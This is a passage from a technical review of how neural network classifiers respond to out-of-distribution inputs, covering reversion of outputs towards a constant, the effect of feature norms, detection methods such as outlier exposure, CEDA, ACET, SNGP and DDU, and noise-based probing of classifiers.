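| 200 ImageNet classes | Sketches and artistic renditions | ResNet-50 |
| Product photographs (OfficeHome) | Clip art, art and other photographs | ResNet-50 |
| 17 classes of living things | New subclasses of the same classes | ResNet-18 |
| 26 classes of non-living things | New subclasses of the same classes | ResNet-18 |
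| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT, a transformer |
| Skin lesion images | Patients from other countries | ResNet-34 |
| Faces labelled with ages (UTKFace) | Blurred faces | VGG-style network |

The last two datasets have numerical labels, so their networks used the Gaussian loss. For the datasets with classes, some networks used cross-entropy and others used squared error. The squared-error networks predicted the reward for each possible action, which was 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

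To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple second classifier to distinguish it from the training data. For images, this was a linear classifier that used features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier assigns to test inputs being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means it cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

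For the cross-entropy networks, the distance between a prediction and the constant is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$. With $K$ balanced classes, it ranges from 0 for an even spread to $\ln K$ for complete certainty, which is 2.30 for ten classes. The researchers calculated the distance for each input and then averaged the distances. If they had averaged the predictions first, a two-class network that confidently labelled half its inputs "cat" and half "dog" would have seemed to predict an even spread, even though each prediction was far from even.

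As the OOD score rose, the outputs moved closer to the constant. This held fairly consistently across the three losses, and for both convolutional networks and the transformer. The Gaussian loss provides the most distinctive evidence, because networks trained with it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 predicted larger standard deviations as the inputs became less familiar. Smaller outputs alone could explain the cross-entropy results, since a classifier's probabilities even out when its logits shrink, but they would not explain this increase.

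The OOD score can be high for a test set that contains only one kind of training image, because such a set is easy to recognise, even though the network handles those images well. The Amazon result is weaker than the others because the researchers kept only the foreign reviews that the network misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about their errors anyway.

### Lower confidence on foreign inputs

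Hendrycks and Gimpel's detection method, now a standard baseline, relies on a similar pattern. It flags an input as unfamiliar if the classifier's confidence is low. They trained one network to label the parts of speech in newspaper articles, then tested it on other text. Its mean confidence was 81% on tweets and 93% on weblogs, whose style is closer to that of newspapers.

Their image results do not follow the same order. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks had a mean confidence of 72% and 56% on photographs of scenes, but 77% each on Gaussian noise, which surely resembles the training photographs less than scenes do.

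Outputs can also remain far from the constant. The MNIST network's mean confidence on Gaussian noise was 91%, which implies an average distance of at least 1.80 from an even spread, out of a maximum of 2.30. On uniform noise, its mean confidence was 83%, which implies an average distance of at least 1.47. These networks used the GELU activation, so high confidence on noise is not specific to ReLU networks.

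### How biases come to dominate

A layer computes $W\phi + b$, where $\phi$ is the vector of activations from the previous layer, $W$ is the weight matrix and $b$ is the bias vector. Only $\phi$ depends on the input. Kang and colleagues measured the average squared length of $W\phi$ on increasingly rotated digits in a small MNIST network, and on increasingly noisy photographs in a CIFAR-10 network. In the later layers, this average fell as the rotation or noise increased, and the drop was larger in deeper layers.

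Outputs often drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs because a trained weight matrix amplifies some directions much more than others. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first of two features by 2 and the second by 0.1. A familiar input with features (1, 0) produces a signal of length 2. An unfamiliar input with features (0.3, 0.95) has almost the same length but produces a signal of length 0.61. A bias vector of length 0.5 would be a quarter as long as the first signal and about four-fifths as long as the second.

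In the trained networks, the researchers measured the share of the features' squared length that lay along the directions the next matrix amplifies most. This share fell as the inputs became less familiar. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reviews *neural collapse*, a tendency that suggests how severe the shrinkage could be. Towards the end of training with $K$ classes, the differences between the class averages in the last hidden layer occupy only $K - 1$ dimensions, and the final weights line up with them. With ten classes and 512 features, an unfamiliar input whose feature vector pointed in a random direction would have only about 9/512 of its squared length in those dimensions, or about 13% of its length. Real feature vectors do not point in random directions, so they should usually keep more of their length.

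To find out what the biases produce by themselves, Kang and colleagues replaced the signal at one of the final layers with zero and ran the rest of the network. The output was close to the optimal constant solution, both for a network trained with cross-entropy and for one trained with squared error.

Training only partly explains this. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for the output bias of class $k$ is the average predicted probability of that class minus its frequency in the training data. If training brings this gradient to zero, the average prediction over the training set matches the class frequencies. The prediction for a feature vector of zero could still differ from those frequencies, so the match that the researchers found is an empirical result.

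The features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 shrank in the same way on sketches and artistic renditions. MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks showed similar trends with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. The drift therefore does not require normalisation, although normalisation can bound a network's outputs on very large inputs.

### A theorem for simplified networks

Kang and colleagues also analysed the shrinkage mathematically for fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. They assumed two classes, inputs of length at most 1, and training with an exponential loss and infinitely small steps.

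Earlier work showed that such training favours the smallest weights that still classify every training example by a fixed margin. If the network is deeper and wider than the task requires, its weight matrices become nearly rank one, meaning that each passes on little except the part of its input along a single direction. Training inputs must have reasonably long feature vectors on average, because otherwise the network could not produce the outputs that the margin requires. If the features of foreign inputs have a component of at most $\epsilon$ along the favoured direction in any layer, the theorem bounds the average size of the output by approximately

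$$C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $C_0$ and $C_2$ are constants.

The researchers hypothesise that unfamiliar inputs miss the favoured direction. Their measurements support this, but the theorem does not prove it. The theorem's bound is also loose. Its second term tends to 1 as the network gets deeper, so the bound does not force the output towards zero even when $\epsilon = 0$. The argument in the proof is more convincing than the final bound because it includes a tighter expression for the part of the signal outside the favoured direction, which does tend to zero with depth.

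A separate result covers networks whose only bias term is at the output. If the labels are −1 and 1, the trained bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If the two classes are equally common among these examples, the bias is zero, which corresponds to even odds. If the class balance near the boundary differs from that of the whole dataset, the bias may not be close to the optimal constant.

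### One label at low confidence

Outputs that are nearly constant can still give almost every input the same label. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the bias terms give class A a logit of 0.1 and the others a logit of 0. On unfamiliar inputs, the remaining signal makes the gap between A and any other class vary around 0.1, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average gap is then five standard deviations above zero, so each other class beats A on fewer than one in three million inputs.

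The classifier therefore assigns more than 99.999% of the unfamiliar inputs to class A, but with a typical confidence of only 10.9%. The distance between these predictions and an even spread across the classes is about 0.0005.

The features must shrink a great deal before the biases determine the label. Suppose the full signal from an unfamiliar input favours class B by 6 over every other class, while the biases still favour A by 0.1. The table shows what happens as the signal shrinks.

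| Signal remaining | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | B | 97.8% |
| 50% | B | 68.8% |
| 20% | B | 26.7% |
| 5% | B | 12.9% |
| 1% | A | 10.9% |

The label changes when 1.7% of the signal remains, long after confidence has fallen. Many noise images receive far more confidence than the input does at that point, so biases probably do not explain most of the dominant labels observed on noise. Consistent with this, Dai found that "bird", the dominant label on noise, did not have the highest output bias.

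The loss can make the constant solution more useful than an arbitrary label. In the reward experiment with ten classes, the constant solution predicts a reward of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. A system that picks the action with the highest predicted reward will therefore abstain when its outputs are close to the constant.

Kang and colleagues tested this on four datasets. As inputs became less familiar, the reward networks abstained more often and their lead in reward over ordinary classifiers grew, but the ordinary classifiers could not abstain. With these rewards, naming a class earns more on average than abstaining only if the class has more than an 80% chance of being correct, so a classifier that abstained below a confidence threshold would have been a stronger baseline. The researchers included one as an upper bound, but they calibrated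 its confidence on the out-of-distribution data.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Features can also shrink because an unfamiliar image lacks the patterns that the network has learned to detect. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that this is the main reason a low maximum logit is a good sign of a novel class. On this view, the score measures the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

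In one experiment, a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes activated about 10 features above a threshold of 1 for images of those classes, and about 6 for images of the other four. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) used such a split to track how the feature norm, the length of the vector of activations, changed during training. Known and unknown classes began with similar norms, but those of the known classes then grew much more. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) had already reported, using MNIST digits and Devanagari characters, that unknown inputs often have smaller feature norms.

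Dietterich and Guyer used photographs with known object outlines to test whether the missing features belong to the object or the background. They trained a network on eight classes and held out seven. They blurred the object in each photograph, leaving its outline and the background intact, and recorded which activations changed.

For the foreign image with the lowest maximum logit, the features' contributions to that logit added up to 7.5 less than their average on familiar images. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of this shortfall. Across all 857 foreign images, such features accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum logit. In the images with the highest maximum logits, they were even more active than usual.

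The hypothesis also predicts the failure that Li and colleagues described, in which a foreign object has the features of a known class and the network confidently assigns it to that class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes anomalies that consist of new features, which the network may not represent. For example, a familiar machine with an unfamiliar part attached could still activate all the usual features.

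### Feature norms in newer models

*DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a detection method, still treats as a basic observation that well-trained classifiers produce consistently larger features for familiar images. But Müller and Hein (2025) argue in *Mahalanobis++* that this does not hold in general and that much of the earlier evidence came from simple networks trained for a very long time.

They examined SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Its feature norms varied strongly both between and within ImageNet classes, so a small norm does not by itself identify a foreign image. A small norm can even make a foreign image harder to detect. The Mahalanobis detector flags an input if its feature vector is far from every class average, after adjusting for the spread of the features. When the researchers artificially shortened the feature vectors of foreign images, the detector missed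 more of them.

With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 58.2% of the photographs in NINCO, a set showing objects from outside the ImageNet classes. With a different transformer, whose ImageNet accuracy was lower but whose feature norms varied less, it accepted 31.3%. Completely black or single-coloured images often escape detection for the same reason, as they activate the network only weakly. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models.

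*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) suggests that small feature norms reflect weak evidence for a class, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. It examined training methods that deliberately manipulate feature norms to separate unknown inputs from known ones. These methods also pulled the features of the known digits 1 and 9 towards zero, because those digits resembled the unknown examples used in training.

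*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a related explanation for why unfamiliar inputs produce weak signals. It treats a trained network's output as its starting output plus corrections from the training examples. An example's correction is large if its gradient is similar to the new input's, meaning that the same weight changes would affect both. Unfamiliar inputs receive "weak or ambiguous corrections". Weak corrections alone do not predict the optimal constant, because without any corrections the output would stay at its random starting value. The bias terms could explain the drift towards the constant, since training them shifts the output for every input.

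### Why scaled inputs behave differently

The drift towards a constant and the ReLU theorem of Hein and colleagues can both hold for the same network. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by ten multiplies every logit by ten. Suppose a familiar image produces a gap of 6 between the logits of two classes, and an unfamiliar image of the same length produces a gap of only 0.6. The confidence on the unfamiliar image is 65%. Scaling that image by ten raises the gap to 6 and the confidence to 99.8%. Enough scaling can offset any loss of signal from poor alignment, unless the loss is complete. The shrinkage theorem excludes this case by limiting the length of the inputs.

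*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) argues that outputs grow without limit only in networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation layers, partly because softmax probabilities are bounded. But those probabilities can still approach 1, as the ReLU theorem proves for softmax classifiers. For classifiers, the length of the input and the use of normalisation therefore matter more than the softmax.

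Their experiments also show that a network's output can level off far from the optimal constant. They trained small networks to compute $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side of that range and 23 on the other. The optimal constant would be 3 under squared error with evenly spread training points.

The outputs of networks with GELU units kept growing in both directions in 14 of 15 cases. In the exception, all the input weights were positive, so every unit's output approached zero as $x$ became very negative, and the network's output returned to the output bias. The same network's output can therefore grow in one direction and revert to a constant in another.

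### Natural changes, noise and adversarial inputs

The evidence that outputs drift towards a constant is strongest for natural changes that remove familiar detail, such as replacing photographs with sketches, and for gradual corruptions such as blur. The effect of noise is less predictable. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs moved the outputs towards the constant, but the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 0.825 on smoothed noise images that contained no photograph.

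Kang and colleagues found an exception in networks that predict age from faces. Blurring the faces shrank the networks' internal features and moved the predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, enlarged the features and moved the predictions further away. The predicted ages also rose as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noisy images contained more of a familiar pattern than many real faces do, although they looked less natural.

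Adversarial inputs are the other exception they report. They altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than the originals, but the network's outputs for them were further from the constant, and their features were larger in every layer. A likely reason is that the alteration aligns the input with the network's weights, whereas unfamiliar inputs are normally misaligned with them, which makes their features shrink. An attacker with access to the gradients can therefore avoid reversion, even if natural changes to the same images would cause it.

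## How training and design change the response

Ordinary training uses only images of the known classes, so the loss does not control how a network responds to noise or other out-of-distribution inputs. Researchers have tried to change that response by adding such inputs to the training data or by redesigning the network's last layers.

### Training on noise with a uniform target

Hein and colleagues mixed noise images into the training data and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. They called the method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). If $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ for an input $x$, the loss is

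$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\max_k \ln p_k(Z)\right]$$

The training loss is the usual cross-entropy over $N$ labelled images plus a weight $\lambda$ times the average log confidence on noise images $Z$. With ten classes, this average is lowest when every class has a probability of 0.1. Hein and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which made half of each training batch noise.

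The noise was the smoothed kind described earlier, made by blurring uniform noise and shuffled training images and then restoring the contrast. This gave the noise some broad light and dark areas, as photographs do.

CEDA lowers confidence on the sampled noise images, but the network may still be confident about other images close to them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore replaces each noise image with the worst one nearby:

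$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\max_{\lVert u - Z\rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \max_k \ln p_k(u)\right]$$

The condition under the first maximum requires each pixel of $u$ to be within $\epsilon = 0.3$ of the same pixel of $Z$. Hein and colleagues approximated this maximum with 40 steps of gradient search. By a rough count, each training step therefore takes about 20 times as much computation as with CEDA. They tested with a stronger search of 200 steps.

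The table shows the mean confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks.

| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise optimised for confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
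| CIFAR-10 test images altered by search | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

CEDA and ACET both reduced confidence on smoothed noise to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. When a search optimised the noise to raise confidence, only ACET kept it low on datasets other than MNIST. On MNIST, CEDA also kept it low, with a mean of 0.102.

Training on noise with ACET barely changed the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show classes it was not trained on. The AUROC for detecting them was 0.852, compared with 0.856 after ordinary training. Confidence on images of house numbers fell sharply, perhaps because they contain large smooth areas, like the blurred noise used in training.

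CEDA and ACET had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. On MNIST, the error rose from 0.51% with ordinary training to 0.74% with CEDA and 0.66% with ACET.

The test noise was generated the same way as the training noise, so these results are weak evidence about other kinds of noise. A better test is the earlier one in which Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform noise and returned it to the valid pixel range. Ordinary networks were more than 95% confident about nearly all of those images. With ACET, the share fell to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but it was still 50.2% on SVHN. Scaling inputs without returning them to the valid range could still raise confidence to 99.9%, as the ReLU theorem predicts.

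Training a classifier toward a uniform target on noise limits its confidence, but the same class could still have a slightly higher probability than the others on every noise image, as with the nearly constant outputs discussed earlier.

### Outlier exposure with real images

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, uses a large collection of real images instead of noise. The target is again an even spread over the $K$ classes:

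$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\!\left[-\ln p_y(x)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\!\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x')\right]$$

where $x'$ is a foreign image and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. This part and the noise part of CEDA's loss are both lowest at an even spread, but they differ when the network is confident. Suppose it gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.999 on a foreign image. The gradient on that class's logit is $0.999 - 0.1 = 0.899$ under outlier exposure and only $1 - 0.999 = 0.001$ under CEDA's loss, so outlier exposure corrects confident mistakes much more strongly.

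Outlier exposure does not guarantee better detection of inputs that differ from the training outliers. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with natural images as outliers. Detection improved on most test sets of unknown classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from natural images.

Their network also became less accurate on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on altered images of the known classes fell by more than 10%. A damaged photograph of a cat may look more like the outliers than like a clean photograph of a cat, and the network has learned to give low confidence to images that resemble the outliers. Noise training could also reduce accuracy on altered images. Hein and colleagues measured accuracy only on clean test images, so their results don't rule this out.

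A classifier's confidence need not become misleading when corrupted images lower its accuracy. Of the several methods Rashid and colleagues tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, training with outlier exposure produced the confidence that best matched the networks' accuracy.

The method is still in use. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives C4, a large collection of web text, as an example of an outlier set for language data, and argues that detectors should adapt to however many outliers are available. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that detectors trained on labelled familiar and foreign data tend to outperform others, but only work well if the data are complete, relevant and accurate. This is hard to ensure for a system that may receive unforeseen inputs.

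### An added class that dominates far away

A classifier can also learn an extra class for foreign inputs. An ordinary extra class does not prevent high confidence far from the data, because its logit grows at the same rate as the others and may lose to one of them. Rashid and colleagues changed its formula. If $G(x)$ is the feature vector in the last hidden layer, the known classes keep their usual logits, while the extra class gets

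$$z_{K+1}(x) = w_{K+1} \cdot G(x)^2 + b_{K+1}$$

where the square applies to each feature separately and every entry of $w_{K+1}$ is positive. When the features grow, this logit grows with their square and eventually overtakes the rest.

Suppose a single feature equals the scale $t$ of the input, a known class has the logit $0.8t$, and the extra class has the logit $0.01t^2 - 5$. At $t = 10$, the known class has the higher logit, 8 compared with −4. The extra class has the higher logit above about $t = 86$, and at $t = 100$ its logit is 95, compared with 80 for the known class.

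Rashid and colleagues proved that the probability of a known class cannot tend to 1 as the input grows, whatever network produces the features. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the extra class eventually becomes the predicted class for almost every starting input, provided the features keep growing along the ray. Neither result gives the distance at which this happens, and in the example the known class remains more probable over a wide range.

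The squared features do not help with out-of-distribution photographs of normal size, so the network also has to learn the extra class from examples of outliers, for which Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 images. Li and colleagues' test with keyboards and porcupines suggests that a network trained this way assigns out-of-distribution inputs to the extra class only when they resemble the outliers it was trained on.

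### Bayesian last layers

The Bayesian method of Kristiadi and colleagues needs no outlier data. It can start from an ordinary trained network and treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. This keeps confidence below 1 on scaled inputs but does not guarantee that probability is spread evenly across the classes. The method mainly adds the computation and memory needed to estimate and store the uncertainty of those weights.

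This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, typically in proportion to one over the square root of its size. In the earlier two-class example, confidence far from the data settled at about 93%. Four times as much training data would halve the uncertainty and raise this limit to 99.4%, and sixteen times as much would raise it to 99.996%.

Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer on features from an ImageNet network to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the layer got worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary layer. They argue that uncertainty about the weights cannot be the right measure of whether an input is out-of-distribution, because this uncertainty would vanish with unlimited data even though such inputs would still exist.

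### Distance-aware networks

A distance-aware network should become less certain as an input moves away from the training data. Liu and colleagues introduced SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) in 2020 to achieve this. It constrains the hidden layers, replaces the usual output layer, and uses only the ordinary training data.

The constraint applies to residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input to produce $h(x) = x + g(x)$. Spectral normalisation limits how much the weights in $g$ can stretch a vector. If $g$ changes by at most $c$ times the distance between two inputs, with $c < 1$, then

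$$(1-c)\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\leq\; \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \;\leq\; (1+c)\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

One classifier design prevents two inputs that are far apart from ending up with the same features. Its output layer is a Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on similarity to the training examples, much as an RBF network does. For an input far from all of those examples, the layer's uncertainty returns to its level before training, which should lower the classifier's confidence.

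The guarantee weakens with depth. For $c = 0.5$, ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. The inequality also does not cover layers that discard information, such as pooling, which can give different images the same features. The constraint limits what the network can learn, and the output layer has to store information about uncertainty. Distance also does not solve the problem of telling similar classes apart, because an unknown kind of dog may lie very close to the known ones.

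Rashid and colleagues tested a related approach, DDU, which fits a mixture of bell curves to the features of the training images and flags inputs whose features fall where the mixture's density is low. The table compares DDU with the methods that use outliers, listing the percentage of foreign inputs each method accepted when the threshold let 95% of familiar images pass.

| Method | CIFAR-10: noise times 10,000 | CIFAR-10: six foreign sets | CIFAR-100: noise times 10,000 | CIFAR-100: six foreign sets |
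|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 77.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 11.7 | 100 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary extra class | 20 | 5.7 | 20 | 27.5 |
| Extra class with squared features | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 25.9 |
| Density of the features (DDU) | 0 | 38.0 | 0 | 66.0 |

The six foreign sets are four image datasets and two kinds of noise with valid pixel values. The two kinds of extra class did about equally well on these sets, so the squared features mattered only far from the data. The 20% figure for the ordinary extra class is an average over five runs with an error of 20 percentage points, which is consistent with four runs catching all the scaled noise and one missing all of it.

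DDU caught all the scaled noise without training on any outliers, but it did much worse than the extra classes on the six ordinary sets. On MNIST, it accepted 47.7% of ordinary foreign inputs, while a standard network accepted 10.9%. So a guarantee about very distant inputs is not evidence that a method works on realistic ones.

### Noise as extra images of rare classes

Noise can also improve accuracy on familiar images. OPeN (oversampling with pure noise images), which Zada, Benou and Irani proposed in 2021, is for datasets in which some classes have few examples. A common remedy is to show the rare images more often, but the network may then memorise them. OPeN replaces some of these repeated images with noise and keeps their labels. An image of class $i$ becomes noise with probability

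$$\left(1 - \frac{n_i}{\max_j n_j}\right)\delta$$

where $n_i$ is the number of images in the class and $\delta$ is usually 1/3. If the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest has 50, this probability is zero for the largest and 33% for the smallest.

Lee and Lee (2023), in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, repeated the experiments on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 with those class sizes. Accuracy on a balanced test set was 81.2% with ordinary training, 83.2% when rare images were repeated in training, and 85.0% with OPeN. Compared with repetition alone, OPeN raised accuracy on the two rarest classes by 8.2% and lowered it on the two most common by 0.9%.

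The gain depended on a form of batch normalisation that computes the mean and spread of noise images separately from those of photographs. With standard batch normalisation, accuracy was 81.8%, lower than without noise. On the full, balanced CIFAR-10, adding noise raised a large network's accuracy from 87.2% to 88.6% but slightly lowered a smaller network's accuracy.

Lee and Lee also passed 1,000 noise images through trained networks, which put every image in class 2, 4 or 6. In the usual CIFAR-10 numbering, these are bird, deer and frog. None of them is among the three rarest classes, even though OPeN labels noise with the rarest classes most often.

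The noise contains no information about its label, so a network can do no better than predict how often each label occurs on noise. By the formula above, the six rarest classes would each account for 12% to 13% of the noise labels if the repetition evened out the classes. When the probabilities are that close, small errors in the network can determine which class ranks first. Lee and Lee also found that noise images formed one tight cluster in the last hidden layer, even in a network that had never trained on noise. This clustering would explain why the labels were so concentrated.

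### Class averages from heavily corrupted images

The noise images in OPeN have labels but no trace of the class. Tahmassebpur and colleagues studied images that keep a faint trace. With probability $p$, they replaced each pixel with uniform noise. At $p = 0.75$, people can hardly recognise the images, but small, fully connected networks trained on them still correctly labelled 80% to 90% of clean MNIST digits and 70% to 80% of the images in Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST.

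Averaging many corrupted images from the same class can still reveal the class. Suppose a pixel has a mean brightness of 0.8 in one class and 0.2 in another, and $p = 0.9$. After corruption, the two means differ by only $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$, while the pixel's brightness varies by about 0.3 from image to image. But with 6,000 images per class, the difference between the two averages varies by about 0.005, so the averages make the classes easy to tell apart.

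The researchers proved that infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained with squared error rely on such averages when nearly all of the input is noise. Apart from random fluctuations, the network assigns a clean image $x$ to the class $i$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k\,(\bar{x}^i_k - \bar{x}_k)$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels, $\bar{x}^i$ is the average clean image of class $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all training images. This is a centroid classifier, which chooses the class whose average the image most resembles. The form of the rule does not depend on the network's depth or activation function.

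The ratio of the signal to the random fluctuations is proportional to $(1-p)^2 d N/C$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $C$ the number of classes. Halving the share of surviving pixels, $1-p$, therefore requires four times as many training images to compensate. In experiments designed to match the theory, networks of finite width followed the centroid rule closely but began to depart from it when less than about 90% of each image was noise.

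The rule can also be used to predict how a network would label pure noise, though the researchers did not test this. Because the rule is linear in the pixels, the gap between two classes' scores has a fixed part, the same for every noise image, that depends on the sum of their weight differences. The theory assumes images whose pixel values add up to zero, so the class averages and the weight differences do too. The fixed part is then zero, and each class should beat any other on about half of the noise images. A network that followed the rule exactly would not give nearly all noise one label, although classes with unusual averages would tend to win more often.

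### Detection of foreign inputs in 2025 and 2026

A network can easily detect the kind of noise it was trained on. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-100 network had an AUROC of only 0.672 on smoothed noise, while networks trained with CEDA or ACET both reached 1.000. Some artificial images are harder to detect, such as the single-coloured images that the Mahalanobis detector missed.

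Foreign images from closely related classes remain hard to detect. The benchmark *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026) takes its foreign images from ImageNet's own validation set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, every supervised classifier tested also accepted most of the foreign ones, even with the best of 21 detectors. Variants of the Mahalanobis detector did best for six of the eight models, but only by small margins.

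The benchmark also tested models that compare images with text. For six of eight such models, adding a large vocabulary of words for out-of-distribution things improved on the best logit-based score by 1.4 to 8.7 percentage points. As with outlier exposure, information about possible out-of-distribution inputs helped.

Li and colleagues argue that detectors without such information measure the wrong thing. Confidence-based scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label to choose, and feature-based scores measure whether the input produces unusual features. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different source.

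A small example of the feature problem is a ResNet-18 trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. When it was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images to find out how much of the error any detector could avoid. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier had an error of more than 5% on a difficult set of unknown ImageNet-like classes. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it. Actual detectors did much worse, largely because they used features that were irrelevant to the particular out-of-distribution set. The best choice of features for one set often made detection worse on another.

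The objection also applies to modelling the familiar data directly. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The model that fits the familiar data best rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although foreign values are far more likely to lie near 2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred very far to the left fits the familiar data very poorly, but it ranks larger values as more foreign and reaches an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible.

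Whether some of the critique's evidence shows a failure depends on what the detector is for. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same task with different sentences, so accepting its examples is not necessarily a mistake. Li and colleagues themselves recommend that models handle such changes well instead of flagging them.

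*Decodable but Not Detectable*, a July 2026 paper by one independent researcher, is the closest thing to a reply, though it describes itself as complementary to the critique. Its main finding was the benchmark whose out-of-distribution classes included a training class. A check of 24 standard dataset pairs flagged only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set, and the paper attributes that result to the difficulty of the pair. Benchmark errors of this kind therefore probably do not explain the generally poor results on related classes.

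The paper's other experiments support the critique. In 19 settings without the error, a linear classifier trained with foreign examples had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without access to such examples matched it. The networks' responses contained most of the information needed to recognise foreign inputs, but the detectors could not isolate the useful part.

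## Reading a classifier's preferences with noise and designed inputs

The labels a classifier gives to noise depend on what it has learned, so researchers can use noise to probe it. The share of noise images given each label shows which classes the classifier favours. The images contain more information, because those given the same label tend to share the features that pushed the classifier towards it.

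### Averaging noise by label

A. J. Ahumada introduced this idea to the study of human vision in 1996. In a typical experiment, a person sees one of two faint signals buried in noise and says which one it was. Borji and Lin give the formula for the result, called a classification image:

$$c = (\bar{n}^{12} + \bar{n}^{22}) - (\bar{n}^{11} + \bar{n}^{21})$$

Here $\bar{n}^{sr}$ is the average noise pattern over all trials with signal $s$ and response $r$. Noise that resembles signal 2 makes people more likely to answer 2, so the difference shows which parts of the image influence the answer. A neural classifier can answer millions of times, so the signals are unnecessary. The researcher feeds it pure noise, groups the images by predicted label and averages each group.

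For a linear unit and Gaussian noise, this average recovers the weights. Suppose the pixels are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the unit gives label 1 when $w \cdot x + b > 0$. Each image has a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along $w$ affects the label. The rest is equally likely to point either way whatever the label, so it averages to zero. This leaves

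$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{label } 1] = \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{\Phi(a)}\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad a = \frac{b}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(a)$ is the share of the noise that gets label 1. Apart from its length, the average is a copy of $w$.

An average over $n$ images also contains a random error of length about $\sigma\sqrt{784/n}$ for images of 784 pixels. The table shows how well the average would match the true weights after one million noise images, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

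| Share of noise with the label | Images to average | Match with the weights |
|---|---|---|
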